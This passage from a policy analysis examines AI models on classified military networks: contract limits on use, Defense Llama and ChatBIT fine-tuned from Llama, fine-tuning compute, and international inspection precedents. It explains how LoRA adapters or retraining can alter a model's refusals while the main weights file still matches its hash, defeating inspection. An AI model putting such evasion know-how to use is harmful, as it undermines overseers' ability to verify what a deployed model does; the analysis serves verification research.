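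There are reasons to be suspicious of the claim that the released document was not the final version. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. When The Intercept asked about the clause, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was in the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not final and promised the correct one, without giving a date.

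A mix-up in a records office could explain all of this, and Evans's denial is specific enough that it would be embarrassing if it were false. Bliss's denial is narrower because it doesn't rule out that the phrase appeared in a contract that is no longer active. The signed text would settle the matter. The 27 February agreement, which covers classified networks, has a section with the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted everything under it.

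Evans's account confirms that the Pentagon asked for such a clause, but its practical meaning is less clear. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that it probably meant "little or no safeguards". It might instead have meant only a greater willingness to handle classified material, as with Claude Gov.

A refusal rate is easier for an inspector to check than the other terms in these contracts because it can be measured without knowing what anyone used the model for. An inspector with access to the model could give it a few thousand prompts agreed in advance and count the refusals. The result would depend heavily on the choice of prompts, and "minimal" would have to be defined as a number.

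### What a breach would look like, and what a developer could do about it

Violations of Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare would have left different evidence. Mass surveillance would appear only as a pattern across many prompts. Lethal autonomous warfare might involve few typed prompts or none, because the integrator's software would pass the model's output to a weapon without a person's approval. The best evidence would be the lack of an approval step in that software. An inspector could perhaps check for this without reading secret prompts, although the weapon system's design would also be secret.

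Checking compliance with OpenAI's terms requires the same evidence, plus a legal judgment about whether a policy required human control in that situation or whether the surveillance was intentional. The government's own lawyers would normally make that judgment first, and their opinion might be classified.

An "any lawful use" clause with no other limits adds nothing to check, since only illegal use would breach it. The people best placed to notice a breach would be those who already look for illegal conduct, such as inspectors general, the congressional intelligence committees and employees willing to report it.

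| Terms | What would count as a breach | Who might notice | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two bans | Mass surveillance of Americans, or lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful | The users, the integrator or the host | None of them had to tell Anthropic, as far as is publicly known |
| OpenAI's limits | Independent control of weapons where the rules require a human; intentional domestic surveillance | The same people, and perhaps OpenAI's cleared staff | It takes a legal judgment, and the staff cannot publish what they see |
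| "Any lawful use" alone (probably Google and xAI) | An illegal act | Government watchdogs and whistleblowers | The government usually judges its own legality first |

If a developer did find out about a violation, its obvious remedy would be to end the contract, but the copies already on the network would keep working, and the developer could only withhold new versions. Even its ability to do that was in doubt in February 2026, when Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic keep supplying Claude.

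The developer could sue. A company with a contract claim against the federal government can normally recover money, but it can rarely get a judge to order the government to honor the contract. A developer whose contract is with an integrator may have to sue the integrator instead. In either case, the developer would have to prove in court what happened on a classified network, and the government could block the evidence as a state secret.

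In 2011, in a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the US Supreme Court held that state secrets made it impossible to judge the contractors' defence, and left both sides where they had been when the case began. If a court ruled the same way in a dispute over limits on a model's use, the developer would have no remedy, however strong its evidence.

Since September, making a complaint has also carried a new risk. Henderson warned that a company in Anthropic's position would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". Unless the full court reverses the ruling, a developer that discovers a breach and tries to enforce its terms may give the Pentagon grounds to exclude it, and that risk would make most companies hesitate to ask questions.

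An international agency would be worse placed than the developer, because it would not be a party to the contract and could not sue over it. It could ask states to put similar limits in a treaty. Anthropic's bans would be a better starting point for this than the other terms, because they forbid the same conduct whatever a country's own law allows. A treaty allowing "any lawful use" would let each government do whatever its own legislature or ruler had made legal.

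## Llama and other models altered by their military users

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, so a government can put Llama on a classified network without Meta's help or knowledge. Meta may know who downloaded the files from its own site, but any of those people could copy them or post them elsewhere, and nobody keeps a list of everyone who has a copy. Anthropic, by contrast, sent particular versions of Claude to particular hosts and could later say which ones it had sent.

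People who have a model's weights can retrain it. A contractor for the US military has retrained Llama, and so have researchers linked to the Chinese military. Customers of some classified clouds can also retrain closed models, using tools the clouds provide.

### Meta's ban and its exception

Hays (2024) reported in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies* that Meta, like OpenAI, had at first prohibited military use of its model. Meta's ban was in Llama's acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that accompanies the licence.

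On 4 November 2024 Meta made an exception for the United States to its ban on military use of Llama. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Llama was available to US agencies working on defence and national security and to the companies that support them, but did not mention the ban. He named 14 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Lockheed Martin, Microsoft, Palantir and Scale AI.

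The exception gave these users permission to use Llama 3, which was already on the internet. A file that an agency downloaded in October was identical to one it downloaded in December.

Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Chinese military researchers were using Llama, and Gizmodo linked Meta's announcement to that news. The report may have influenced the timing, but the American work began before it. Lockheed Martin (2024) announced on 4 November that more than 40,000 of its US employees were already using a text tool that its engineers had built Llama into. Scale AI, which prepares training data and builds AI tools for the government, had finished a military version of Llama 3 by that day, and it had users on classified networks.

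According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), Scale had worked on this version for the past year. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, so Scale must have spent the earlier months on something else, perhaps an older Llama or the training data. Scale did nearly all the work while Meta's public policy prohibited military use. It probably had private permission, since Clegg named it as a partner on the day it unveiled the model. If so, the public policy did not reliably show even what Meta allowed.

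Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) extended the offer of Llama to some allied governments. Other countries' armed forces apparently remained under the ban on military use. In July 2025, RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, still described Llama 3's policy as prohibiting military applications and said this was hard to enforce once a model is public.

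### Which uses of Llama were on classified networks

Meta later wrote that "dozens of industry stakeholders" were using Llama to support America's military and intelligence agencies. Most of the uses that Meta and its partners described could be on either classified or unclassified networks.

| Who | Use of Llama | Source | On a classified network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Defense Llama, for military planning and intelligence work | DefenseScoop | Yes, on several, according to Scale, which would not name them |
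| Lockheed Martin | Searching text, writing code, flight simulation | Lockheed Martin; Meta | Not stated; the text tool runs on the company's premises |
| Legion Intelligence, for US Special Operations Command | SOFChat, which drafts intelligence reports and processes video | Meta | Not stated |
| EdgeRunner AI | A model that runs on ordinary laptops without a connection | Meta | Not stated |
| Amazon Web Services and Snowflake | Access for the military branches | Meta | "Highly sensitive" networks, with no level given |
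| Oracle | Combining aircraft maintenance documents | Clegg | Not stated |
| IBM | Llama in agencies' own data centers and clouds | Clegg | Not stated |

SOFChat's users write intelligence reports, so some of them may well be on a secret network, but Meta did not say so. EdgeRunner's product would be a problem for an inspector at any classification level, because a copy on a laptop needs no server or network and a unit can take it anywhere.

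Defense Llama is the only clear case. Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery, told DefenseScoop that some users in the combatant commands and other military groups already had access to it on "certain networks". Scale was promoting a new product, so his statement is reasonable evidence that people were trying the model on classified systems but weak evidence that they relied on it.

Tadross said Llama was altered because ordinary models refused too many requests. Officials had put commercial models on secure networks, but the models still would not answer some questions about warfare. An officer planning an exercise might get a response advising a diplomatic solution and, by Tadross's account, would slam the laptop shut.

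Scale collected texts that included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and the Pentagon's policies on armed conflict and AI ethics. It then used supervised fine-tuning, in which the trainer shows the model example prompts with good answers and adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. To improve the tone, Scale's staff also used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the responses that people prefer. They based many of their examples on the intelligence agencies' style guides.

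In a demonstration, Tadross asked which munition would destroy a hardened structure with the least damage to a civilian building nearby. Defense Llama gave a long answer, while another company's model responded with an apology that the question was outside its scope. A question about Iran's tactics against coalition forces had much the same result. Comparing Defense Llama with the original Llama 3 would have been more informative, since some of the difference may have come from Meta's model rather than Scale's training. The demonstration also didn't test whether the advice about munitions was any good.

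Defense Llama makes it harder for an inspector to establish whether anyone has altered a model since handover. Scale altered Meta's Llama 3 and offered the result through its own platform, Donovan, so the weights on the classified network could be exactly the ones Scale delivered and still differ from the ones Meta published. The inspector would need to ask Scale about the changes, since Meta might know nothing about them. Outsiders cannot examine Defense Llama because Scale offers it only in controlled government environments, but an inspector with access could compare it with the original Llama 3, which anyone can download. The inspector would need Anthropic's help to check Claude Gov in the same way.

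### ChatBIT

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on Llama 2 13B, an older model with 13 billion parameters. They came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. According to a Reuters report carried by The Japan Times (2024), the researchers wanted ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions.

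Chinese military researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama on 100,000 military dialogues, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. Meta responded that military use violated its terms.

ChatBIT is strong evidence that the licence did not control who copied or altered Llama. It is much weaker evidence that the Chinese army depends on American models, because the researchers described a tool for potential use and built it on a small model that Meta had already replaced with a newer generation. Charles King, a technology analyst, told ClearanceJobs that the Chinese military had used Llama to improve drone performance, but Reuters described an intelligence tool. King was right, though, that a developer that publishes its weights has to assume that users will follow its rules.

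Outsiders learned about ChatBIT because its makers wrote a paper. If they had kept quiet, Meta would probably never have found out.

Meta's ban on military use may have restrained American users more than Chinese ones. A large US contractor has lawyers, and federal contracts to protect, so it would want permission before building a product on Llama, while a Chinese military laboratory had little reason to worry that Meta would sue. An international agency should therefore expect licence terms to do very little to control open weights.

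### Open models in 2026

The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026 include two suppliers of open models, NVIDIA and the NVIDIA-backed start-up Reflection. Breaking Defense reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary, described open source as "a new effort here at the department". But Scale had put Defense Llama on classified networks in 2024, so Michael presumably meant that the department was now making agreements directly with the developers of open models.

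NVIDIA's agreement centers on its Nemotron models, which it designed for agents that carry out tasks in several steps, according to TechSpot.

Palantir also plans to deploy Nemotron on air-gapped systems. According to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, agencies will be able to run customised versions on their own machines, train them on their own data, own the resulting weights, and keep improving the models with new data and user feedback. An agency that retrained its model regularly might have a new set of weights every few weeks, and only the agency and its contractor would know how the versions differed.

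NVIDIA's account of Palantir's work is evidence of a plan more than of a military deployment. It is mostly about what Palantir "will" do, and its examples of government work are food safety and highways.

Military systems probably run more open models than have been announced. In November 2024 several people familiar with the work told Hays that parts of the Pentagon were testing models from companies including Meta and Mistral, a French developer that publishes many of its weights. Hays did not say whether the tests were on classified networks. It is also unclear whether Defense Llama was still in use in 2026.

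NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that open source improves safety and security because users can inspect the models. I would give inspection less weight than he does in a buyer's choice of model, because nobody can find a backdoor by reading a file of billions of numbers.

 The stronger attraction for the Pentagon, after its dispute with Anthropic, is probably that the supplier of an open model cannot take it back.

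### Training on classified data

A model can use a secret document without any change to its weights if the integrator's software finds the document and adds it to the user's prompt. Fine-tuning on the document does change the weights, and the model may then reproduce parts of the document for other users.

Customers of Microsoft's top secret cloud have had authorized tools for altering open models since January 2025, because Azure Machine Learning can train models as well as run them. Microsoft also promised not to use customers' data to fine-tune OpenAI's models unless the customer chose to do so, which implies that customers could fine-tune them. OpenAI would not see the training data. But Microsoft said it makes the same promises to customers of its other clouds, so they are weak evidence that anyone could fine-tune GPT-4o on the top secret one.

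In 2026 the Pentagon was discussing a larger step, letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, which cited a US defense official. The training would combine a company's model with the classified data in accredited data centers. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff with clearances would see it only in rare cases. Officials planned to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the training worked.

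The Decoder wrote that models had until then only processed classified data and had not been trained on it. Microsoft's authorization doesn't contradict this, because a customer may have had the tools and never used them. But the authorization means that an agency could have trained a model on secret documents before 2026 without any AI company taking part, and the official may not have known.

Training a model on classified data would make its weights classified. The developer could not take the altered model back to its offices, and a government that might have let a foreign inspector examine an ordinary copy of Llama would have a good reason to refuse access to the altered one.

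Fine-tuning would also make a mistake hard to undo. Feldman (2026) argues in *The Collection Fallacy* that US intelligence rules assume information moves in separate units that officials can tag, oversee and delete. A fine-tuned model does not store a document in one place. If an agency discovered that it had trained a model on records it was not allowed to keep, the reliable remedy would be to discard the new weights and retrain from an earlier version without those records.

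Labels such as "government-tuned" and "military-tuned", the term used in DefenseScoop's September report, do not show who did the training. Anthropic made Claude Gov itself and says its improvements include better command of important languages. Scale, a contractor, made Defense Llama. The "OpenAI Mission Models" in the disputed document that The Intercept obtained would have been OpenAI's work. DefenseScoop described Grok for Government as "tailored for federal use", which could refer to the weights or only to the software around them. None of these is a documented case of government staff retraining a frontier model.

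### How much computing fine-tuning takes

Engineers estimate the computing needed for training as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to make a prediction and about four to work out how to change the weights.

Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on one billion tokens, about 1.5 million pages of English, takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or 4.2 × 10^20, operations. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3, takes 15,000 times as many.

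An accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 performs about 400 trillion operations a second in practice, so a server with eight of them performs about 3.2 × 10^15. The table shows how long each job takes at that speed. The first row is a job about the size of ChatBIT, assuming 500 tokens in each of its 100,000 dialogues and a single pass through them.

| Job | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Time on one server |
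|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a ChatBIT-sized model | 13 billion | 50 million | 3.9 × 10^18 | 20 minutes |
| Fine-tuning a larger model | 70 billion | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | A day and a half |
| Training the larger model from scratch | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 62 years |

Memory can be a tighter limit than speed. Changing every weight with the usual methods takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer also has to store information about how each weight is changing. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 1,120 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes in a server of eight H100s. The agency would need at least two such servers, or one with newer, higher-memory accelerators.

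Good training examples are usually harder to get than computing time. Scale needed people who knew military doctrine and could write answers in the style an intelligence officer expects, and that work takes months. An inspector looking for signs of fine-tuning might therefore learn more from the staff and datasets than from the computers.

### Merged changes and adapters

A trainer can save the results of fine-tuning in two ways. Writing the changes into the model's own weights produces a new file of the same size with a different hash. Putting them in an adapter, a small separate file that the server loads alongside the original, leaves the original file unchanged.

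The most common kind of adapter uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights are arranged in large grids of numbers. The trainer leaves each grid, W, unchanged and trains two much thinner grids, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then behaves as if its weights were W + BA.

A grid of 8,192 by 8,192 contains about 67 million weights. If B and A are each 16 numbers wide on their shorter side, together they contain 2 × 8,192 × 16, or about 262,000, which is 0.4% as many. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, adapters of this width take up roughly 400 megabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the model at 16 bits per weight. Training also needs much less memory because the original weights do not change, so one server of eight H100s is enough.

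An adapter this small cannot add as much new knowledge to a model as full fine-tuning can, but it can change the model's tone and make it refuse less. These changes were most of what Scale wanted from Defense Llama.

An inspector who checked only the main weights file would find that it matched the developer's version exactly and could wrongly conclude that nobody had altered the model. The inspector would also have to ask which other files the server loads. One server can keep a single copy of the weights in memory and apply a different adapter for each group of users, so an inspector counting copies would find only one, even though planners and intelligence analysts could be using models that behave quite differently.

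The host can also turn an adapter into a merged change by adding BA to W and saving the result, which takes minutes. Going back is just as easy for anyone who kept the original file, and a fresh copy of an open model is always available to download.

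## Whether an international agency would have the right to look

No international agency has a legal right to inspect an AI model on a classified network. The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both exclude military systems, and the United Nations deals with civilian and military AI in separate forums. Older agreements on nuclear material and chemical weapons give inspectors some standing in secret military matters, but states have barely used the relevant provisions.

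### The exclusions in European law

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). The exclusion applies regardless of who does the work, so a contractor that runs a model for a defence ministry is as exempt as the ministry.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption only weakly. Under recital 24, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, a system sold for civilian purposes also falls outside the Act when someone uses it for military ones (text hosted by the data protection firm DATUREX), so the same weights can be subject to the Act in a hospital and exempt in an army headquarters.

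The Act does put some duties on developers of general-purpose models sold in Europe, including keeping technical documentation that EU officials can request. Officials could learn a good deal this way about a commercial model that a European army later installed, but they would not learn of the installation. The Act does not cover the Pentagon's copies, because nobody has put them on the European market.

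artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives the lawmakers' reasons. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and military activity comes under public international law, which they considered the better framework. That would be more convincing if international law had any rules on who may examine a military model.

Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that other laws may limit the exception, and that national security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice. These arguments could matter for a police force that buys a model for counter-terrorism, but they are unlikely to help anyone who wants to see a secret military network, the clearest case the exception covers. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, so a lawyer relying on the exact wording would need the consolidated text.

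The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has a separate AI convention, which the United States signed on the day it opened for signature. Under Article 3, a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law. The article also excludes defence without conditions: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

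A government could therefore choose to apply the convention to an intelligence agency's use of Claude, but not to the armed forces' use, which the convention excludes. The NSA, as an intelligence agency inside the Pentagon, could probably claim either exclusion.

The European Commission (2025) traces the defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's Statute. The organisation has never dealt with defence, so the exclusion is poor evidence that the negotiators considered military AI and chose to exclude it. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption", which is slightly unfair because the clause has a condition attached. But the convention relies on national reports and meetings of the parties and has no inspectors, so no outsider could check whether a government had met the condition.

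### What the 2026 initiatives ask of military systems

On 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks. He wanted it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wanted states to develop it within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

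The list does not mention military systems. A commercial model is an "advanced AI model" wherever it runs, so the oversight could in principle extend to copies on a classified network. But nothing in the list indicates that Guterres meant this.

He did discuss military AI the next day, in a speech to the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he warned about AI-enabled targeting, said the line between civilian and military uses was blurring, and repeated his call for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. He also urged states to use the UN's new scientific panel and annual dialogue to agree on common ways to evaluate and verify risks.

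Those two bodies cannot examine the military uses he was worried about. The resolution that set them up, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), limits their activities to "the non-military domain". The Assembly's earlier resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, does not cover civilian AI. Each process therefore covers only some uses of a model such as Claude, which both insurers and soldiers have used.

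The military process has also made little progress. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva the following June, where states would share views on military AI, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. The United States and Russia voted against even these exchanges.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most of what is on these networks. As Bruun and colleagues explain, governments usually define such weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A language model that summarises reports for an analyst does not meet that definition, even if the analyst then chooses a target. The draft the expert group was discussing in 2025 had five parts and, judging by their headings, none was about international inspection.

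Initiatives outside the UN are no stronger on this point. ThePrint reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit on military AI in Spain endorsed 20 principles on its use, and that the United States and China did not. The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command.

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the Paris declaration on frontier models of 9 November 2026, but the United States is not on the list of signatories. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) neither includes nor excludes military use. It commits developers to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and to have ways of shutting down model operations "within their control". Anthropic cannot switch off Claude on a Pentagon network, so the shutdown commitment doesn't apply there. All three companies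 could keep every commitment in the declaration without ever mentioning copies of their models on classified networks.

### Why a company's consent would not be enough

Even if Anthropic or Amazon invited an international inspector in, the inspector would still need the US government's permission to see classified information. Under a 2009 executive order, a person may see it only if an official has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information for authorized government work. The inspector would normally be found ineligible, because the government reserves full security clearances for US citizens. Foreigners with rare skills can sometimes get a limited authorization, but it goes only up to the secret level and excludes intelligence material, so it would not give them access to JWICS, the top secret network.

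The company cannot waive these rules, because the secrets belong to the government. An employee who showed an inspector the prompt logs could go to prison, and the company could lose the clearance its classified business depends on.

A developer has more freedom with the copy of the weights at its own offices. Anthropic, for example, could let an inspector examine its copy of the Claude Gov version it had delivered, if its contract and export controls allowed it, but the inspector would learn nothing about the copy on the classified network.

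Unlike the company, the government can release classified information to foreign governments and international organisations, as it does with NATO. It also let Russian inspectors into American nuclear missile bases under arms treaties with Moscow. US secrecy law would therefore stop a company from cooperating with an agency on its own, but it would not stop the United States from agreeing to inspections by treaty.

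### Submarine fuel and paragraph 14

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids these states from building nuclear weapons, but not nuclear-powered submarines. Navies with such submarines do not want inspectors aboard. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, addresses this conflict.

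A state that wants to use the paragraph tells the IAEA what the activity is. It must make clear that the use breaks no promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that it will not use the material in weapons while inspections are suspended. The state and the IAEA then agree on an arrangement that sets out, as far as possible, when safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

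The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but its agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". It can negotiate terms such as timing and reporting, but it cannot ask where the submarine goes.

No state had completed such an arrangement by the end of 2025, although the clause dates from the early 1970s. Australia was still negotiating one. It plans to buy nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and build more with Britain under the AUKUS partnership, and their reactors will arrive sealed and fuelled with highly enriched uranium. Brazil is building its own submarine and making the fuel itself, so more of its work happens in places the IAEA would normally inspect. Brazil has been discussing special procedures since 2022, under a similar article of the agreement it shares with Argentina.

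The AUKUS arrangement was still in dispute in September 2026. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) was a response to other states at the IAEA's board, under an agenda item on the transfer of nuclear material to Australia. China has argued for years that all the IAEA's members should have a say in the arrangement, while the AUKUS partners regard it as a matter for Australia and the IAEA. Also in September 2026, South Korea told the IAEA it wanted consultations on submarines of its own, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026).

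Paragraph 14 is the closest precedent for AI on classified networks, because it lets an agency keep some knowledge of an item in secret military use. But negotiations under it take years and concern a few reactors that each run for decades, while AI developers replace their models every few months. An AI agreement would need one standing arrangement for all deliveries, because each version would be obsolete before a separate negotiation over it finished.

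The resumption of safeguards would not carry over to model weights either. When a submarine is retired, the IAEA can measure the uranium that comes out of it and compare the amount with what went in. An agency could not tell from a returned weights file how many copies remained on the government's networks.

### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than paragraph 14 and has no exemption for military sites. Any member state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request a challenge inspection of any place in that state's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

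Under managed access, the inspected state can shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. The convention lists measures such as covering sensitive equipment and logging off computers. These measures do little to hinder a search for nerve agent, but they would hide most of what an AI inspector had come to see.

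The timetable would not suit AI either. The state can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. A chemical plant is hard to clean in that time because traces stay in pipes and soil, but an administrator could delete a model from every server in an afternoon. While they wait, the inspectors may check goods vehicles leaving the site but not people leaving on foot, who could carry out a frontier model on a pocket-sized drive.

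No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, although the US government has publicly accused both Russia and Iran of violating it. A state that requested one would have to reveal some of its intelligence, might provoke a retaliatory request, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

The right may still have deterred some cheating, since deterrence would leave no record. But no state has exercised the right in almost 30 years, so it is weak evidence that a government would open a top secret data center on demand. The law that Congress passed to carry out the convention also lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception, so a president who used this power would probably put the United States in breach.

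Chemical weapons are also easier to inspect for because the convention bans them completely. A complying state has no chemical arsenal to hide, so any secrets an inspector might see by accident are about other things. Using a language model on a classified network is lawful and would probably remain so under most agreements. A complying state could therefore still have secret deployments, and inspectors would be looking directly at them.

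### Should an agreement cover military deployments?

The main argument for covering classified networks is that an exemption can make the rule ineffective. James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, made this argument about submarines in 2021. He warned that other states could use a naval reactor programme as cover for developing nuclear weapons. Iran had told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to build naval reactors at some point.

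The danger is greater with AI, because the same model serves civilian and military customers. A limit on training would achieve little if a government could avoid it by moving the computers to its defence ministry. Most of the leading American developers now have agreements to supply classified networks, so an exemption for every model with a military customer would cover most American frontier models. An exemption only for the copies on military networks would be much narrower, and supporters of an exemption should have to specify which of the two they mean.

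Guterres's speech to the Security Council adds an argument about accountability. If algorithms increasingly shape decisions about killing, an agreement that covers chatbots but not targeting has the wrong priorities. But he did not propose inspecting military networks, and a ban on certain weapons does not require a right to inspect them.

The first argument for leaving military systems out is that states would otherwise refuse to join. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at the February summit that governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma", wanting responsible limits but afraid of restricting themselves more than their adversaries. He was explaining why so few countries had endorsed 20 principles that involved no inspections. The 50 countries that declined would be unlikely to accept foreign officials on their classified networks.

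The United States took this position before, when it gave the IAEA wider access to its civilian nuclear industry but excluded "activities with direct national security significance". Such an exemption does not have to ruin a treaty. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though it leaves the arsenals of five nuclear powers uninspected.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is mainly meant to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons, so it can work without inspecting the five that already had them. But Guterres has said that the capacity to weaponise AI is concentrated in two countries, presumably the United States and China, and a few companies. An AI agreement that exempted those two countries' military systems would exempt most of the systems that worry people.

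There is also good evidence that inspections can leak secrets. In the 1990s UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons, and Saddam Hussein's government complained that they were spying for Washington. In January 1999 American officials told reporters that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Any state asked to admit inspectors to a classified network will remember this. Prompts on the network could reveal military targets, and even the name of the model would help an adversary, who could buy the commercial version and look for inputs that confuse it.

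The argument for inclusion is much stronger for training than for use. Training a frontier model takes a very large site, and an agreement could cover every site above a certain size, military or civilian, without requiring governments to disclose what analysts type. Such a rule would miss fine-tuning, which needs little computing. For everyday use, the objection that inspection would expose secrets seems decisive, at least until some government volunteers to be inspected first.

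### Declaring the handover but not the use

As a compromise between full inspection and full exemption, a state could declare that a developer had handed over a model's weights for classified use without saying what the model was for. This would follow the approach of paragraph 14, under which the IAEA knows how much uranium has gone to the navy but nothing about the navy's operations.

The developer would report each delivery to its own government within a fixed period, and the government would pass the report to the agency. The host would separately confirm receipt. If the two accounts differed, the agency would have reason to ask questions. The table shows what a declaration might contain.

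| Detail | Declared? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and model version | Yes | Identifies the model |
| Hash of the delivered files | Yes | Allows a later comparison, and reveals nothing about the weights |
| Date and host | Yes | Shows who is responsible for the copies |
| Whether anyone has since retrained the model | Yes or no only | The training data may be secret |
| Number of copies | Perhaps a range | An exact figure could show how heavily the military relies on the model |
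| Sites | No | They could become targets |
| Users, prompts and purpose | No | These are the secrets the exemption protects |

A complete declaration would show the agency which model was delivered and give it a baseline for checking whether the model had been altered. It would reveal little about where the model was and nothing about how it was used. The declaration would therefore help the agency a lot in checking compliance with a limit on how capable a military's models could be, but almost not at all with a ban on a particular military use.

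Some of what the United States would disclose is already public. The Pentagon has named eight companies whose technology it intends to put on classified networks, and a federal court has published the month in which the Pentagon began using Claude Gov. The versions, dates and hashes would be new. China has published nothing comparable about its own military networks, so it would reveal more by filling in the same form, and Chinese negotiators would probably point this out.

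A government that considered even the version too sensitive to disclose could give the agency a sealed declaration, to be opened only if a dispute arose. The agency would know that the declaration existed and that nobody had changed it, but could not use it to detect a problem while it stayed sealed.

The largest gap is in models that no supplier delivers. An army can download Llama, and a government can train its own model. In both cases the agency would have only the state's own statement, with no supplier's report to compare it with. A state that wanted to hide a model could use either route, and would have a reason to if the declaration system worked well for purchased models.

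## What can be observed from outside the network

Without entering any classified sites, an outside observer can put a rough upper limit on how much AI training a government could be doing, because training a frontier model takes a site large enough to see from space. But a single server can run such a model, so the observer has little chance of counting the copies on a classified network. There is almost no chance of learning what analysts use the model for.

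The table lists the main outside sources, from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Source | Which model? | Where, and how many copies? | Altered since handover? | What for? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public records | Product name, sometimes a version | Host and classification level | Almost nothing | Occasional hints | Weeks to more than a year late; plans can look like deployments |
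| Register of releases | Exact version | First recipient only | A baseline for comparison | Nothing | Depends on the developer's honesty; misses open weights |
| Satellite images and power data | Nothing | Large sites, but not copies | Nothing | Nothing | Power usually within a factor of 1.4; small sites missed |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Unknown, and hard to test |

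### Public records

Cloud companies publish authorization notices to attract customers, so an observer can read them for free. The notices usually list a service and its security level. Oracle, for example, advertises ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers, at levels from IL2 up to top secret and "Special Access Programs", which are closed to most people with a top secret clearance. That total is little help in finding a model, because it includes both classified and unclassified regions and doesn't show what runs in any of them.

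Announcement dates are wrong in a fairly predictable way. Companies tend to announce a contract before anyone has installed a model, and an authorization after it has been approved. Microsoft announced the authorization of its IL6 service ten weeks after the approval. With both announcements, an observer at least knows the earliest and latest dates the approval could have happened.

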